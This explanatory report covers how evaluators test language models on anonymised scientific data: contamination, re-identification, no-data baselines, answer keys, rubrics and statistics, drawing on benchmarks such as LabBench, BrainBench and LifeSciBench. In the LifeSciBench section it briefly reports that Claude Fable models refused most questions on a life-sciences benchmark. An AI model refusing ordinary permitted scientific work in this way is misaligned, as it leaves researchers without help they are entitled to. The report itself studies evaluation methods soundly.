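# Testing whether language models can predict follow-up experiments and alternative explanations from anonymised scientific data

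## What these tests ask, and why they hide the source

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text, much of it scientific, and answers questions in ordinary language. Scientists now use these models to analyse data and suggest hypotheses, and researchers have begun to test how well the models reason about evidence. In one family of tests, evaluators give a model data from a real study without identifying the study, then ask it to say what the data show, propose the next experiment, and name other explanations that fit the same data. They hide the source because the model may have learned the published answer from the scientific literature, and an answer it recalls can look exactly like one it worked out.

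### Three tasks from one result

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a set of 20 test problems about real laboratory decisions, includes, for example, a result from the records of a drug-discovery laboratory. Experimenters treated cells with four compounds that all kill cells. After 15 minutes they looked at the genes that respond to NF-κB, a protein complex that switches genes on when a cell is under stress. One compound produced a far stronger NF-κB signal than the other three. Nobody had yet tested whether NF-κB plays any part in killing the cells.

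These data show only that genes linked to NF-κB become much more active early on under one of the four compounds. Nobody had interfered with NF-κB to see what changed, so the data don't establish that it causes the deaths.

A follow-up experiment is one that a scientist proposes or runs because of an earlier result. An obvious follow-up here is to block NF-κB, add the compound, and count how many cells still die.

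An alternative explanation differs from the favoured one but also fits the data. If the favoured explanation is that the compound kills cells through NF-κB, one alternative is that the damage switches on NF-κB while something else kills the cells. NF-κB might even be protecting them. Another kind of alternative is that the result is an artefact or that there is no real effect. For example, the experimenters may have given this compound at a higher effective dose than the others.

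The tasks depend on one another. Blocking NF-κB is a useful experiment because the competing explanations predict different results. Deaths should fall if NF-κB causes them, stay about the same if it plays no part, and rise if it protects against them. Proposing a good follow-up therefore usually requires some idea of the alternative explanations, and finding those requires an accurate reading of the data. A model that treats the strong signal as proof of cause has no reason to propose the blocking experiment.

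A model may do one of these tasks well and another badly. When it interprets data, it has the material that settles the answer, but to propose an experiment it has to choose among many reasonable options. Some follow-ups are also so standard in a field that a model can suggest them without considering any alternative explanation. It is easy to list generic alternatives, such as a small sample or a faulty reagent, but much harder to find ones that fit the particular data. In the NF-κB case, four of the five AI agents that Reilly and colleagues tested designed the experiment that would distinguish a cause from a bystander, but ranked it second. Across all 20 problems, the agents met 47% of the grading criteria for identifying what something was, and 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. A high score for interpretation is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan research.

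### Why a published paper makes a poor test

If evaluators left the article's title on this kind of result, a model might be able to complete all three tasks from memory, without examining the data. The results section of a journal article states what the data show, the discussion section often covers alternative explanations and suggests further work, and later papers report the experiments that followed. Any of this may be in the model's training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small trial in which a model's accuracy on five scientific episodes dropped from 87% to about chance once the experimenters disguised the names.

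Researchers call this problem contamination, meaning that a test's questions, answers or source papers are in a model's training data. *Test of Time* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as overlap between the training data and the test itself. For tests built from published studies, though, the source papers matter at least as much as the questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts the forms of contamination by the remedy that fails against each, and concludes that keeping the questions private prevents only leaks of the questions themselves. It gives the example of a private clinical-genomics test written from published case reports, which is contaminated from the day it exists because ordinary web crawls already contain the reports.

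Angulo and colleagues also describe a form of contamination that comes from later discoveries. For example, a model might have to predict, from old evidence, which gene causes a disease. If its training data include the paper that eventually identified the gene, the model is only recalling the answer, even if the question is newly worded. Tests of follow-up experiments are especially vulnerable to this, because evaluators often score answers against the experiment that the scientists ran next. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a set of recommendations for test designers, advises them to investigate whether a test's source materials appear in common training collections. This is hard to do for the leading models, because their developers mostly do not disclose their training data.

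Telling a model to disregard what it knows does not work, so evaluators have to change the material they give it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared two models on forecasting questions about events in late 2024, which only one model's training data covered. Only that model showed an advantage, even though it had been told to answer as if it were ignorant of the events. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on dated facts about the American economy. Instructing it to answer as of a past date cut the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

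### Four defences

The most direct way to hide a study's identity is to remove or replace its title, authors and other identifying details. A test question built from a real study in this way is called an anonymised item. It keeps the real data with all their irregularities, and evaluators can draw on the whole published literature to write such items. The weakness is re-identification, in which a model works out the source study from the remaining content.

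Several results suggest that the content left after anonymisation can still reveal its source. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models received only the titles and abstracts of papers newer than their training data, with five plausible experts for each, and still identified authors often enough that anonymity failed. This also affects tests of follow-up experiments, because a model that can guess the laboratory can also guess what that laboratory tends to do next. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) searched for the publications behind 24 anonymised interviews with scientists who had mentioned their own or other papers, and recovered the specific publication in six cases.

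Disguising data more heavily guards better against recall, but it makes for a poorer test of scientific reasoning if it removes the meanings of the variables. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) renamed the variables in 26 well-known networks and asked models to propose causal links among them. In a network about lung disease, one variable became "mycobacterial_infection", while its description still mentioned tuberculosis. The renaming made several networks much harder to recognise, but Kitson and Constantinou could not rule out that models still recognised them. They also judged that most of the causal hints lay in the ordinary meanings of words such as "rainfall" and "runoff", which scientists also need in order to reason.

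Another defence is to use papers published after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The evaluator can then leave names and context in place. But the real cutoff is uncertain, and each newer model requires newer papers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers don't guarantee the stated cutoff and that a model's knowledge may run a few months past it, so the model's release date is the safe limit. Knowledge can also end before the stated cutoff. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B on their economic facts fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. An evaluator comparing scores before and after the stated cutoff would have divided them at the wrong date. Once a test is public, copies spread through code repositories and discussion forums, and according to *LLM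 Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even tests with restricted access can end up in training data.

Evaluators can also use unpublished records. Reilly and colleagues gave their agents the files that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, and withheld the laboratory's own interpretation and choice. Agents are unlikely to recall a decision that was never published, but outsiders cannot easily inspect such records or judge whether the laboratory chose well.

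The remaining option is to simulate the data. Duan et al., in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, built a test called SciGym, in which a model designs experiments on simulated biological systems and receives simulated results. The designers know the true mechanism because the simulation specifies it. However, Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) points out that nobody knows how closely performance in a simulated laboratory tracks performance on real data.

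Designers combine these defences. The NF-κB problem used unpublished records and also withheld the names of the compounds. CompBioBench, a test from Genentech and Roche, mixes synthetic data with real datasets whose identifying labels have been scrambled or removed. A model with web access can still look up the source during the test, so evaluators also have to cut the connection and review what the model did. Even when the source is hidden, a model can answer from general knowledge of the field. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found that agents could answer most of a set of questions on single-cell biology without any data. A careful evaluator therefore also reports a no-data baseline, the score a model gets when it sees the question and topic but not the data.

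### BrainBench and FrontierScience Bench

Early tests of this kind used the text of papers. In 2024, most scientific tests for language models covered settled facts. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues wanted to test prediction, so in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) they introduced BrainBench, built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a coherent altered version of each of 200 abstracts, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. The task was to pick the real abstract from each pair, so guessing would score 50%.

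Luo and colleagues counted the version with the lower perplexity as a model's answer, rather than asking it to state a choice. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each successive piece of a text, so text that is more predictable to the model has lower perplexity. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, against 63.4% for 171 human experts. Answers from the people with the most expertise on a given item were only 66.2% accurate. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences with the altered result, so they were also drawing on the background and methods.

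The real abstracts appeared word for word in the test, so the models might have memorised them. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage that compresses badly but that the model predicts easily has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, the check may not be very sensitive. For models with known training data, scientific papers inside and outside those data gave largely overlapping values, so it might miss a paper that appeared only once in training. Better evidence is that a small model also beat the experts after the researchers trained it from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items.

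BrainBench gave good evidence that models can predict which way a result will go. It did not require them to propose a next experiment or an explanation, and Luo and colleagues expected human experts to keep supplying the explanations. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used 100 further BrainBench pairs, written by GPT-4, to study how to combine the judgements of people and models.

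In *FrontierScience Bench*, Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict a study's methods rather than its results. They took 88 artificial intelligence papers from 2024, removed the methods and results sections, and deleted hints of the method from the remaining text by hand, in two passes. Four models then wrote the missing methods, and a panel of other models graded each attempt against the original from 1 to 10. All four averaged between 3 and 3.5.

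That low score is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a method could lose marks for differing from the original even if it would have worked as well or better. Other weaknesses would have pushed scores up. All the papers appeared after the October 2023 cutoff of GPT-4o, the first model in the study, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had cutoffs in spring 2024 and may have been trained on some of the papers. Some hints probably also survived the deletions.

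Both tests and the models that took them are now out of date, and later designs have moved in two directions. Some test models on scientific events after the cutoff, including *PreScience* (2026) and the CUSP test of Wu, Lu and colleagues, described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). On CUSP, GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism for an advance from four options 79.2% of the time, but scored 49.1%, no better than chance, on whether a proposed advance would happen. Others give the model data or laboratory files to work through. BioMysteryBench, from April 2026, has 99 questions about real biological datasets, such as which gene the experimenters had disabled, and LabBench followed in September with its decisions from laboratory records. In October Zhang and Li edited the data files themselves, removing or reversing the evidence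 to see whether a model's answer would change with it.

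## How a study is turned into an anonymised question and scored

No published suite seems to set all three tasks (interpreting the data, proposing a follow-up and naming alternative explanations) on the same anonymised datasets. Developers report separate tests instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists BioMysteryBench alongside tests of bioinformatics, protein design, organic chemistry and laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. Two older suites also concern interpretation. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*, BLADE checks whether a model takes analysis steps similar to a human scientist's, and BixBench checks whether its conclusions agree with the scientists'. LabBench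 comes closer to combining the tasks, because its criteria cover both reading the records and choosing the next step. In general, a model's scores on the three tasks come from different studies with different scoring rules, so they can't show whether a model that misreads a dataset also proposes the wrong experiment.

### From a paper to an anonymised item

In an invented example, a laboratory deletes one gene from yeast and finds that the altered yeast survives ten minutes at 50 °C more often than normal yeast. It publishes this result, growth curves for both strains, and the follow-up experiments it ran.

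Test designers need a study whose result left something open and whose next steps are on record. Their choice of studies limits what a score can mean, because published papers contain more experiments that worked than experiments that failed. OpenAI also points out that charts and images selected for papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Practical requirements narrow the choice further. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on follow-ups to scientific papers, used 15 papers from fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each paper had to have a first or last author who would help build the test, and the work had to be computational so that an agent could carry out the follow-up entirely in code. Papers from 2024 or earlier also had to be well cited. These rules are sensible, but they favour successful research.

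*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) used 52 articles from the April to June 2026 editions of the journal *PLOS Biology*. It left out another five because a provider's content filter had blocked all of at least one model's attempts to answer. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, so by September a leading model could have seen the remaining articles in training.

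Next, the designers pick a point in the study and give the model only the evidence that existed then. In the yeast study, that point is after the heat test and before any follow-up. Separating earlier from later evidence is difficult with published papers because scientists write them with hindsight. If the methods section lists an antibody against heat-shock proteins, which protect cells from heat damage, a reader can guess that the laboratory went on to measure those proteins. The separation is easier with laboratory records, which are usually dated.

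A language model can also remove the parts of a paper that would reveal the answer. *Agentic AI Scientists* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to summarise the experiments and methods in each paper, with instructions to leave out the abstract, results and discussion. Other models then had to infer each paper's hypothesis from its summary. They could not copy the hypothesis, but the full list of experiments was a clue, because scientists choose many of their experiments based on a hypothesis. Such a list would also spoil a question about follow-ups, because it would include the later experiments that the model is meant to predict.

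Removing identifying details takes more judgement than deleting the title and authors. In the yeast item, the designers would replace the gene's name with "gene A" throughout and remove the name of the strain if only one laboratory uses it. They would keep the units, sample sizes, timings and controls. Without "50 °C" and "ten minutes", the heat could be mild or nearly lethal, and without the normal yeast there is no baseline for comparison. They would also keep the growth curves, even though cutting them would shorten the item, because the curves could support the best alternative explanation. If they show that the altered yeast grows slowly, losing the gene may protect the cells only by slowing their growth, since slow-growing yeast tends to survive heat better anyway.

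The designers then test for re-identification. They can ask several models to name the paper or the laboratory, with and without web search, and rework any item that a model recognises. A model that cannot name the source may still remember the finding, so designers also compare scores before and after masking suspicious details. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Its designers never included paper titles, and in a further check they masked the names of methods and frameworks, along with phrases in which authors named their own work. The overall pattern of judgements moved by only about one percentage point. Recognition of those names therefore probably does not explain the results, although a model could still recognise a proposal from its content. Changes on individual items could also cancel out and leave the total stable.

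Some tests hide much less information. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), agents predict experimental outcomes with full access to the web, and only the outcome is hidden until scoring. This suits a test of prediction because looking up background is part of the task. The test fails if the outcome, or a paper that reveals it, is already online.

The last steps are to write the answer key and have experts check it. For the yeast item, the key might list four follow-ups that the laboratory ran:

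- put the gene back and see whether the heat resistance disappears;
- delete the gene in a second, unrelated strain;
- slow the growth of normal yeast to the same rate and heat it;
- measure heat-shock proteins in both strains.

Experts who did not write the item then check that the question asks for what the key rewards and that the evidence is enough to reach the answer. These checks matter even when the designers know the true answer. *GeneBench-Pro*, a test of quantitative biology from OpenAI, uses data that its designers generated themselves. External experts reviewed 82 of its 129 problems, and the designers had to redesign some because the data did not determine the intended answer well enough. Items based on real data need at least as much checking, because even the original scientists may be wrong.

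LabBench adds a step in which the designers rework any task that a trial solver passes too easily. This keeps the test from becoming trivial but deliberately lowers scores, so a score of 40% on such a test doesn't mean that agents fail at 60% of ordinary laboratory decisions.

### The answer-key problem

The experiment that scientists ran next is a convenient answer key because it is on record, but their choice reflects budget, equipment and habits as well as reasoning. The yeast laboratory, for example, may have measured heat-shock proteins because it already had the antibody. A model might instead propose following single cells under a microscope to see whether the slowest-growing cells in both strains are the ones that survive. This might separate the two explanations better than measuring the proteins, but it would score zero if the laboratory had no suitable microscope and so never ran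 the experiment.

A model also gets full credit for proposing the same experiment the laboratory ran, even if that experiment was poor. The score therefore measures agreement with one group of scientists, who worked under constraints that the model usually can't see. Telling the model about the budget and equipment would remove part of the problem, but it would not account for the scientists' habits, which they rarely write down.

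Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, faced this difficulty when it built a test from laboratory records. It studied thousands of experiments to find the changes that scientists made to get published protocols working, and had several experts review those changes before turning them into questions. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, by Benchling's co-founder Ashu Singhal, lists "separating idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning" among the main lessons of the work. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%. The expert review makes it less likely that the missing 41% consists of sensible answers that one laboratory happened not to try, but it cannot rule this out.

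One remedy is to accept several answers, which can include follow-ups from other laboratories, from later papers, and from experts who haven't seen the original choice. Scoring still takes little effort and stays consistent, because the grader only has to decide whether a proposal matches an entry in the key. But the key can't list every good answer, and experts with similar training will tend to leave out the same unusual ideas. If a single match earns full marks, each added answer also makes it easier for a routine proposal to succeed.

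A rubric scores a proposal on its properties rather than on whether it matches a listed answer. For the yeast item, the rubric could give separate marks for distinguishing the effect of the gene from the effect of slow growth, including a suitable control, and stating what each explanation predicts. The single-cell experiment could then earn most of the marks even though nobody had listed it. But if the rubric's writers work backwards from the laboratory's decision, as they did for LabBench, the rubric can still favour the laboratory's habits. A criterion such as "measures heat-shock proteins" would again reward a proposal for matching the laboratory's choice.

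Expert review of unmatched answers is the most direct way to credit good proposals that the answer key lacks. Specialists read the proposals that match nothing in the key and accept those that would be at least as informative as the listed ones. They should not know which model wrote a proposal or whether that model had seen the data. Review is slow, specialists disagree, and fluent writing may sway them too much. Review can also only raise scores, unless the specialists check a sample of the matched answers too. Each time they accept a new answer, the evaluators have to rescore every model against the enlarged key so that later models don't get an easier test.

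*Into the Unknown* uses unpublished follow-ups that scientists proposed for their own papers, rather than the historical record. The scientists also stated what a submission must achieve to count as a success. Because these criteria are set before any agent begins, an agent can meet them by a route the scientist did not foresee. But the scientist has already chosen the direction, so the test shows whether an agent can carry out a worthwhile follow-up, but not whether it would have thought of one.

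These remedies work best together. A rubric with several acceptable routes can handle most answers, and experts can grade the few it handles badly. Many evaluators use a model judge for the routine grading, which adds a separate source of error because the judge may disagree with scientists.

### What the data add to the score

Even with a perfect answer key, a model could score points for some proposals without looking at the data, so evaluators also need the no-data baseline. For the yeast item, the version without data might read: "A yeast strain that lacks one gene differs from normal yeast in how well it survives heat. Propose four follow-up experiments."

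Suppose the model then proposes to put the gene back and to delete it in a second strain. Biologists do both after almost any gene deletion, and both are in the key. The model's other two proposals match nothing in the key, so the baseline is b = 2/4 = 0.5.

When the model sees the data, it makes the same two proposals. It also notices the growth curves and proposes to slow the growth of normal yeast before heating it, which is a third match. Its score is s = 3/4 = 0.75. The adjusted score is

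(s − b) / (1 − b) = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The numerator is the credit the model gained by seeing the data. The denominator is the most it could have gained, given its score without them. Here the model gained half of that maximum. An adjusted score of 1 means the model gained all of it, 0 means the data made no difference, and a negative score means the model did worse with the data than without them.

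The adjusted score can mislead if it appears alone. A model with s = 0.75 and b = 0.5 gets 0.5, and so does a model with s = 0.55 and b = 0.1, although the data raised the first model's score by 25 points and the second's by 45. When the baseline is high, small changes in s have large effects. With b = 0.9, a fall in s from 0.95 to 0.92 cuts the adjusted score from 0.5 to 0.2. Evaluators should publish s and b as well, and should average each over the whole test before applying the formula, because the formula divides by zero on any item with b = 1.

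The baseline depends on how much detail the no-data question includes. If that question had mentioned only "an experiment on yeast", the model might have matched one follow-up instead of two. The baseline would then be 0.25 and the adjusted score 0.67, with no change in how the model used the data. A fair no-data question keeps the exact wording of the original and removes only the data.

A low adjusted score means that the proposals depended little on the particular result, though they may still be good. Putting the gene back, for example, is good practice, but a competent biologist would suggest it before seeing the data. Recall can also produce a high adjusted score. If the growth curves allow a model to identify the paper, it will recall the published follow-ups only in the run that includes the data, and the formula will count this recall as reasoning. The baseline corrects only for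 what a model can guess from the topic, so evaluators still need the test for re-identification.

### How many proposals, and how many studies

A model can also raise its score by proposing more experiments. Suppose a yeast biologist could list 12 sensible follow-ups to the heat result, including the four in the key. A model that picked from those 12 at random would match, on average, a third of the key with four proposals, two-thirds with eight, and all of it with 12.

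The adjusted score does not solve this problem. The invented model might do as follows when the evaluators allow it more proposals:

| Proposals allowed | Matches with data | Matches without data | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | undefined |

The model reads the data equally well in every row. Its adjusted score doubles between the first two rows only because a longer list covers more of the key. Evaluators can prevent this by requiring the same fixed number of proposals with and without the data. They can also ask for a ranking and score only the first choice, which is closer to the decision a laboratory faces when it can run only one experiment. Deducting marks for unmatched proposals would also discourage long lists, but it would penalise good ideas that are missing from the key.

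Rubrics have a similar weakness, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* cites this effect, and variation between grading models, as reasons to check answers against known targets instead. That is possible when the designers have generated the data and the question has one correct result, but a question asking for a next experiment seldom has only one correct answer.

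The number of studies determines how precise the score is. Designers often write several questions about one study to make full use of it, but the answers are not independent. A model that misreads the growth curves in a yeast study may fail every question about that study, and a model that recognises the paper may pass them all. An evaluator who treats the answers as independent will report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

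If a model answers 60% of 200 independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. But if the test has five questions on each of 40 studies, answers about the same study may be correlated. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per study and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same study. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples, the interval widens to about 48% to 72%, and the 200 questions are only as informative as about 67 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation can therefore make two models seem clearly different when the test can't distinguish them.

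Evaluators don't need to estimate ρ. They can calculate one average per study and work out the interval from those 40 averages, or repeatedly draw whole studies at random and recalculate the score each time. For an adjusted score, each draw should keep a study's results with and without the data together. Running the model again on the same items evens out random variation in its answers but does not add studies. *Agentic AI Scientists* collected ten answers per paper for each task, but its sample size is still 52 biology papers.

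### Rubric scoring in LifeSciBench

*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), released by OpenAI in June 2026, is the largest published example of rubric scoring in this field. It has 750 tasks and 19,020 criteria, or about 25 criteria per task. The tasks range from interpreting evidence to designing and troubleshooting experiments. The benchmark shows in detail what a rubric can measure, but its tasks are not anonymised and models may browse the internet without restriction, so it does little to stop them from looking things up.

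The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all had doctorates and at least two years of experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Under their guidelines, each grading criterion had to cover a single claim, calculation, decision or constraint, and a grader had to be able to mark it as met or not met from the answer alone. Criteria are worth different numbers of points, and a task's score is the points awarded divided by the points available.

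In one task, a model receives measurements of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. It has to group the spots into four clusters, work out which cells dominate each cluster, and recommend one or two targeted therapies. It earns 10 points for noticing that none of the clusters consists of immune cells, and 3 for acknowledging that drugs which work by releasing the immune system may therefore do little for the patient. The task's writer chose these weights. Another writer might have given more points to the inference than to the observation, and a model that is better at inference would then have scored higher.

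Reviewers checked that each rubric required only what the question asked for. Every task also needed either a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of the domain experts. This rule makes the grading more reliable, but it probably excludes many realistic questions about follow-up experiments, because good scientists often disagree about what to do next. A separate group of 453 reviewers then rated the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they reflected realistic work. This is good evidence that the questions resemble what scientists do, but weaker evidence that the rubrics give credit to every good answer.

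OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports two results for each model. The average score gives partial credit for each criterion met, while the pass rate is the percentage of tasks on which a model reached 70% of the points. Liu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for the life sciences:

| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
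| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

The gap arises because many answers are partly right. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points on average but passed fewer than one attempt in five. Liu and colleagues suggest that such answers miss a required constraint, use the wrong evidence, contain an incomplete calculation, or never connect the reasoning to a usable conclusion. An answer can therefore discuss a follow-up experiment sensibly without giving a plan that a laboratory could carry out.

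Both the average and the pass rate are needed, because models with the same average can have different pass rates. A model that earned 60% of the points on every task would average 60% and pass none. A model that earned full marks on half the tasks and 20% on the rest would also average 60% but pass half. The second model would be more useful to a scientist who could tell its good answers from its bad ones. The pass rate also depends on the threshold, and an answer that earns 70% of the points may still get the most important thing wrong.

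GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the tasks that contained only text and 28.1% of those that came with files or web links. This suggests that models do worse when working from data than from a written description. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and those with files may be harder for other reasons, so the comparison is not a no-data baseline. That would require the same tasks with the files removed.

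In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported newer scores of 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because those models refused most of the questions. The announcement does not specify whether the percentages are average scores or pass rates, and it refers to a version of the test called "Gold v1", which may differ from the set of 750 tasks. GPT-6 Astra is less than three points ahead of GPT-Rosalind if the percentages are average scores on comparable tasks, and 24 points ahead if they are pass rates.

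## Experiments that compare named and hidden versions

An evaluator can measure how much a study's identity adds to a model's score by giving the model the same item twice, once with the real names and once with replacements. If the score is lower with the replacements, the real names were helping. They may have led the model to the published answer, but they also show what the data are about, which any scientist would want to know.

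### Five episodes, named and disguised

Tianyu Wu ran a comparison of this kind in an appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. The task was to recognise a reinterpretation, by which Wu means a new theory that makes the same predictions as an old one with less structure. Einstein's relativity is an example because it kept the predictions of Lorentz's theory of moving bodies but dropped the aether, the undetectable medium Lorentz had assumed.

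The model had 20 billion parameters and open weights, which anyone can download. Wu gave it two candidates at a time and it had to pick the reinterpretation, so guessing would score 50%. Wu used three episodes from the history of physics and two constructed controls. The "named" condition kept the real terms. The "blind" condition replaced every identifier but kept the statistics on how well each candidate fitted the data. The "bare" condition removed those statistics too. The model answered 12 times per episode in each condition, with the candidates in random order.

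| Episode | Named | Blind | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed controls | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Wu concluded that on these episodes the model "behaves as though recalling rather than judging". Wu did not extend this conclusion to other episodes and noted that renaming alone also changes accuracy on school arithmetic.

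The results for individual episodes support this conclusion less well than the totals do. Relativity stayed at 100% throughout. Wu attributes this to the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. That is plausible, but a model that judged the two theories correctly would also score 100%, and Wu reports no check of whether the model could name the disguised episode. The perfect score also raises the blind total from 35% (17 of 48 trials) to 48%, so the total doesn't show that the model was guessing throughout.

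The constructed controls are a bigger problem. If Wu made them up, the model had no history of them to remember, so a model relying on recall should have scored near chance even with the names. Instead it got 20 of 24 right with the names and 6 without them. On dark energy and quasicrystals together, it also got 20 of 24 right with the names, but 11 without them. Accuracy therefore fell further on the items that the model should not have been able to recall. Those items account for 14 of the 23 correct answers lost when the names were hidden.

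Wu never describes the controls, so readers cannot tell why this happened. The original names may have hinted at the answer, as "undetectable field" would. The controls may have resembled a famous episode closely enough for the model to recognise it, or the replacement names may have made the question confusing. A model that guessed independently each time would get 6 or fewer of 24 right only about 1% of the time, so the disguised wording may have biased the model towards the wrong candidate. Wu argues that missing information was not the problem, because supplying the fit statistics did not help. But both disguised conditions lacked the meanings of the terms, so comparing them cannot show how much that affected accuracy.

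The effective sample is also smaller than 60, because the 60 answers are 12 answers to each of five questions, and whatever leads a model to choose wrongly once will probably do so again. Wu's p = 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the named score against chance treats the answers as independent. If the two controls scored alike, the correlation between blind answers about the same episode is about 0.3. By the formula for clustered questions, the 60 answers are then equivalent to about 14 independent ones.

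Wu reports p = 0.03 for the drop from named to blind, roughly what a t-test on the five episode averages would give. A sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, gives p = 0.125, because the average fell in four episodes and did not change in the fifth.

Results from one small model are a poor guide to frontier models, and the error could go in either direction. A larger model has read more, so it may recognise disguised material that this one did not and keep its score by recall. It may also reason better from the evidence the disguise leaves. In Zhang and Li's experiment, which used much stronger Claude models, hiding gene names lowered accuracy only from 94% to 91%. However, those models could work out the answer from data files, whereas Wu's model had only short descriptions of two theories.

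### What renaming removes

Suppose an item reports that a drug raises patients' blood glucose, and the evaluator renames glucose "substance 4". A model that remembers the paper may no longer recognise it. But without knowing that the substance is glucose, neither a doctor nor a model that has never seen the paper could suggest the best alternative explanation, that the patients had just eaten, or an obvious follow-up experiment, measuring their insulin. A lower score would therefore not show whether the model had been relying on memory.

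Meaningful column names help language models make predictions even when the models cannot have memorised the records. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) compared predictions from tables with meaningful column names, such as "Age" and "Glucose", with predictions from the same tables with numbered columns. It repeated the comparison on six newer datasets, including two synthetic ones from 2025 whose records could not have been in the training data. Real names still improved predictions, so memory of old records is unlikely to be the whole explanation. General knowledge of what age and glucose usually predict would produce the same pattern.

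The same ambiguity affects research on equation discovery, in which a model proposes equations to fit measurements of a changing system. *LLM-ACES* (2026) replaced the names of systems and variables with labels such as x₀ and x₁, and the model's error then levelled off at about 10⁻⁴ on a normalised scale. The paper concludes that the task became significantly harder, and takes this as evidence that the disguised version relies less on memorised equations. It may, but hiding the names also removes information that a scientist could use to reason about the system. Knowing that a variable is the size of a population, for example, rules out many equations before one looks at the numbers.

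Renaming can make a question unanswerable. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which removing the key names made both the right and wrong options partly plausible. In a question about quantities, a model began with correct reasoning but reached the opposite conclusion because anonymisation had removed the numbers. Some answers improved by accident. An evaluator who reports only the average change would attribute all of these effects to memory.

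A milder way to hide names is to replace each one with another of the same type. *SynthWorlds* (2025) did this for people and places and also shifted the dates, so a reader could still tell a city from a person. *MemoReason* (2026) compared documents about real entities with versions about fictitious ones. Every model did worse on the fictitious versions when the replacements changed the answer to a reasoning question. On questions about time, the scores of five models fell by between 4.4 and 15.6 percentage points. When the answer stayed the same, the change ranged from a 6-point fall to a 1.5-point rise. Both versions of the documents supplied the facts, so lost background knowledge is a less likely cause here than in tests that replace a table's column names with numbers.

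This method is harder to apply to science. An evaluator can replace a real city with an invented one, but an invented gene has no known function. Replacing the original gene with another real gene from the same family would keep some of the biology but might make the data false.

### Asking the model to identify the study

A re-identification probe directly tests whether a model recognises the source of an item. *DMCD* (2026), which presents a method for finding causal links among variables, used two such probes, and a model could pass either one while failing the other. One probe gave the model the descriptions of a dataset's variables and asked which paper had used the dataset, to test whether the descriptions revealed their source. The other gave it the start of a distinctive sentence from each paper and asked for the rest, to test whether it had memorised the paper's text.

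A model may identify a study without using its result. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou found that several famous networks were still easy to identify under disguised names, and for some the model matched the disguised names to the originals. But the model's suggestions did not clearly help more on networks that were easier to identify. The correlation was 0.14 with short prompts and 0.18 with fuller ones, and neither was statistically significant. With about 26 networks, though, the test could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

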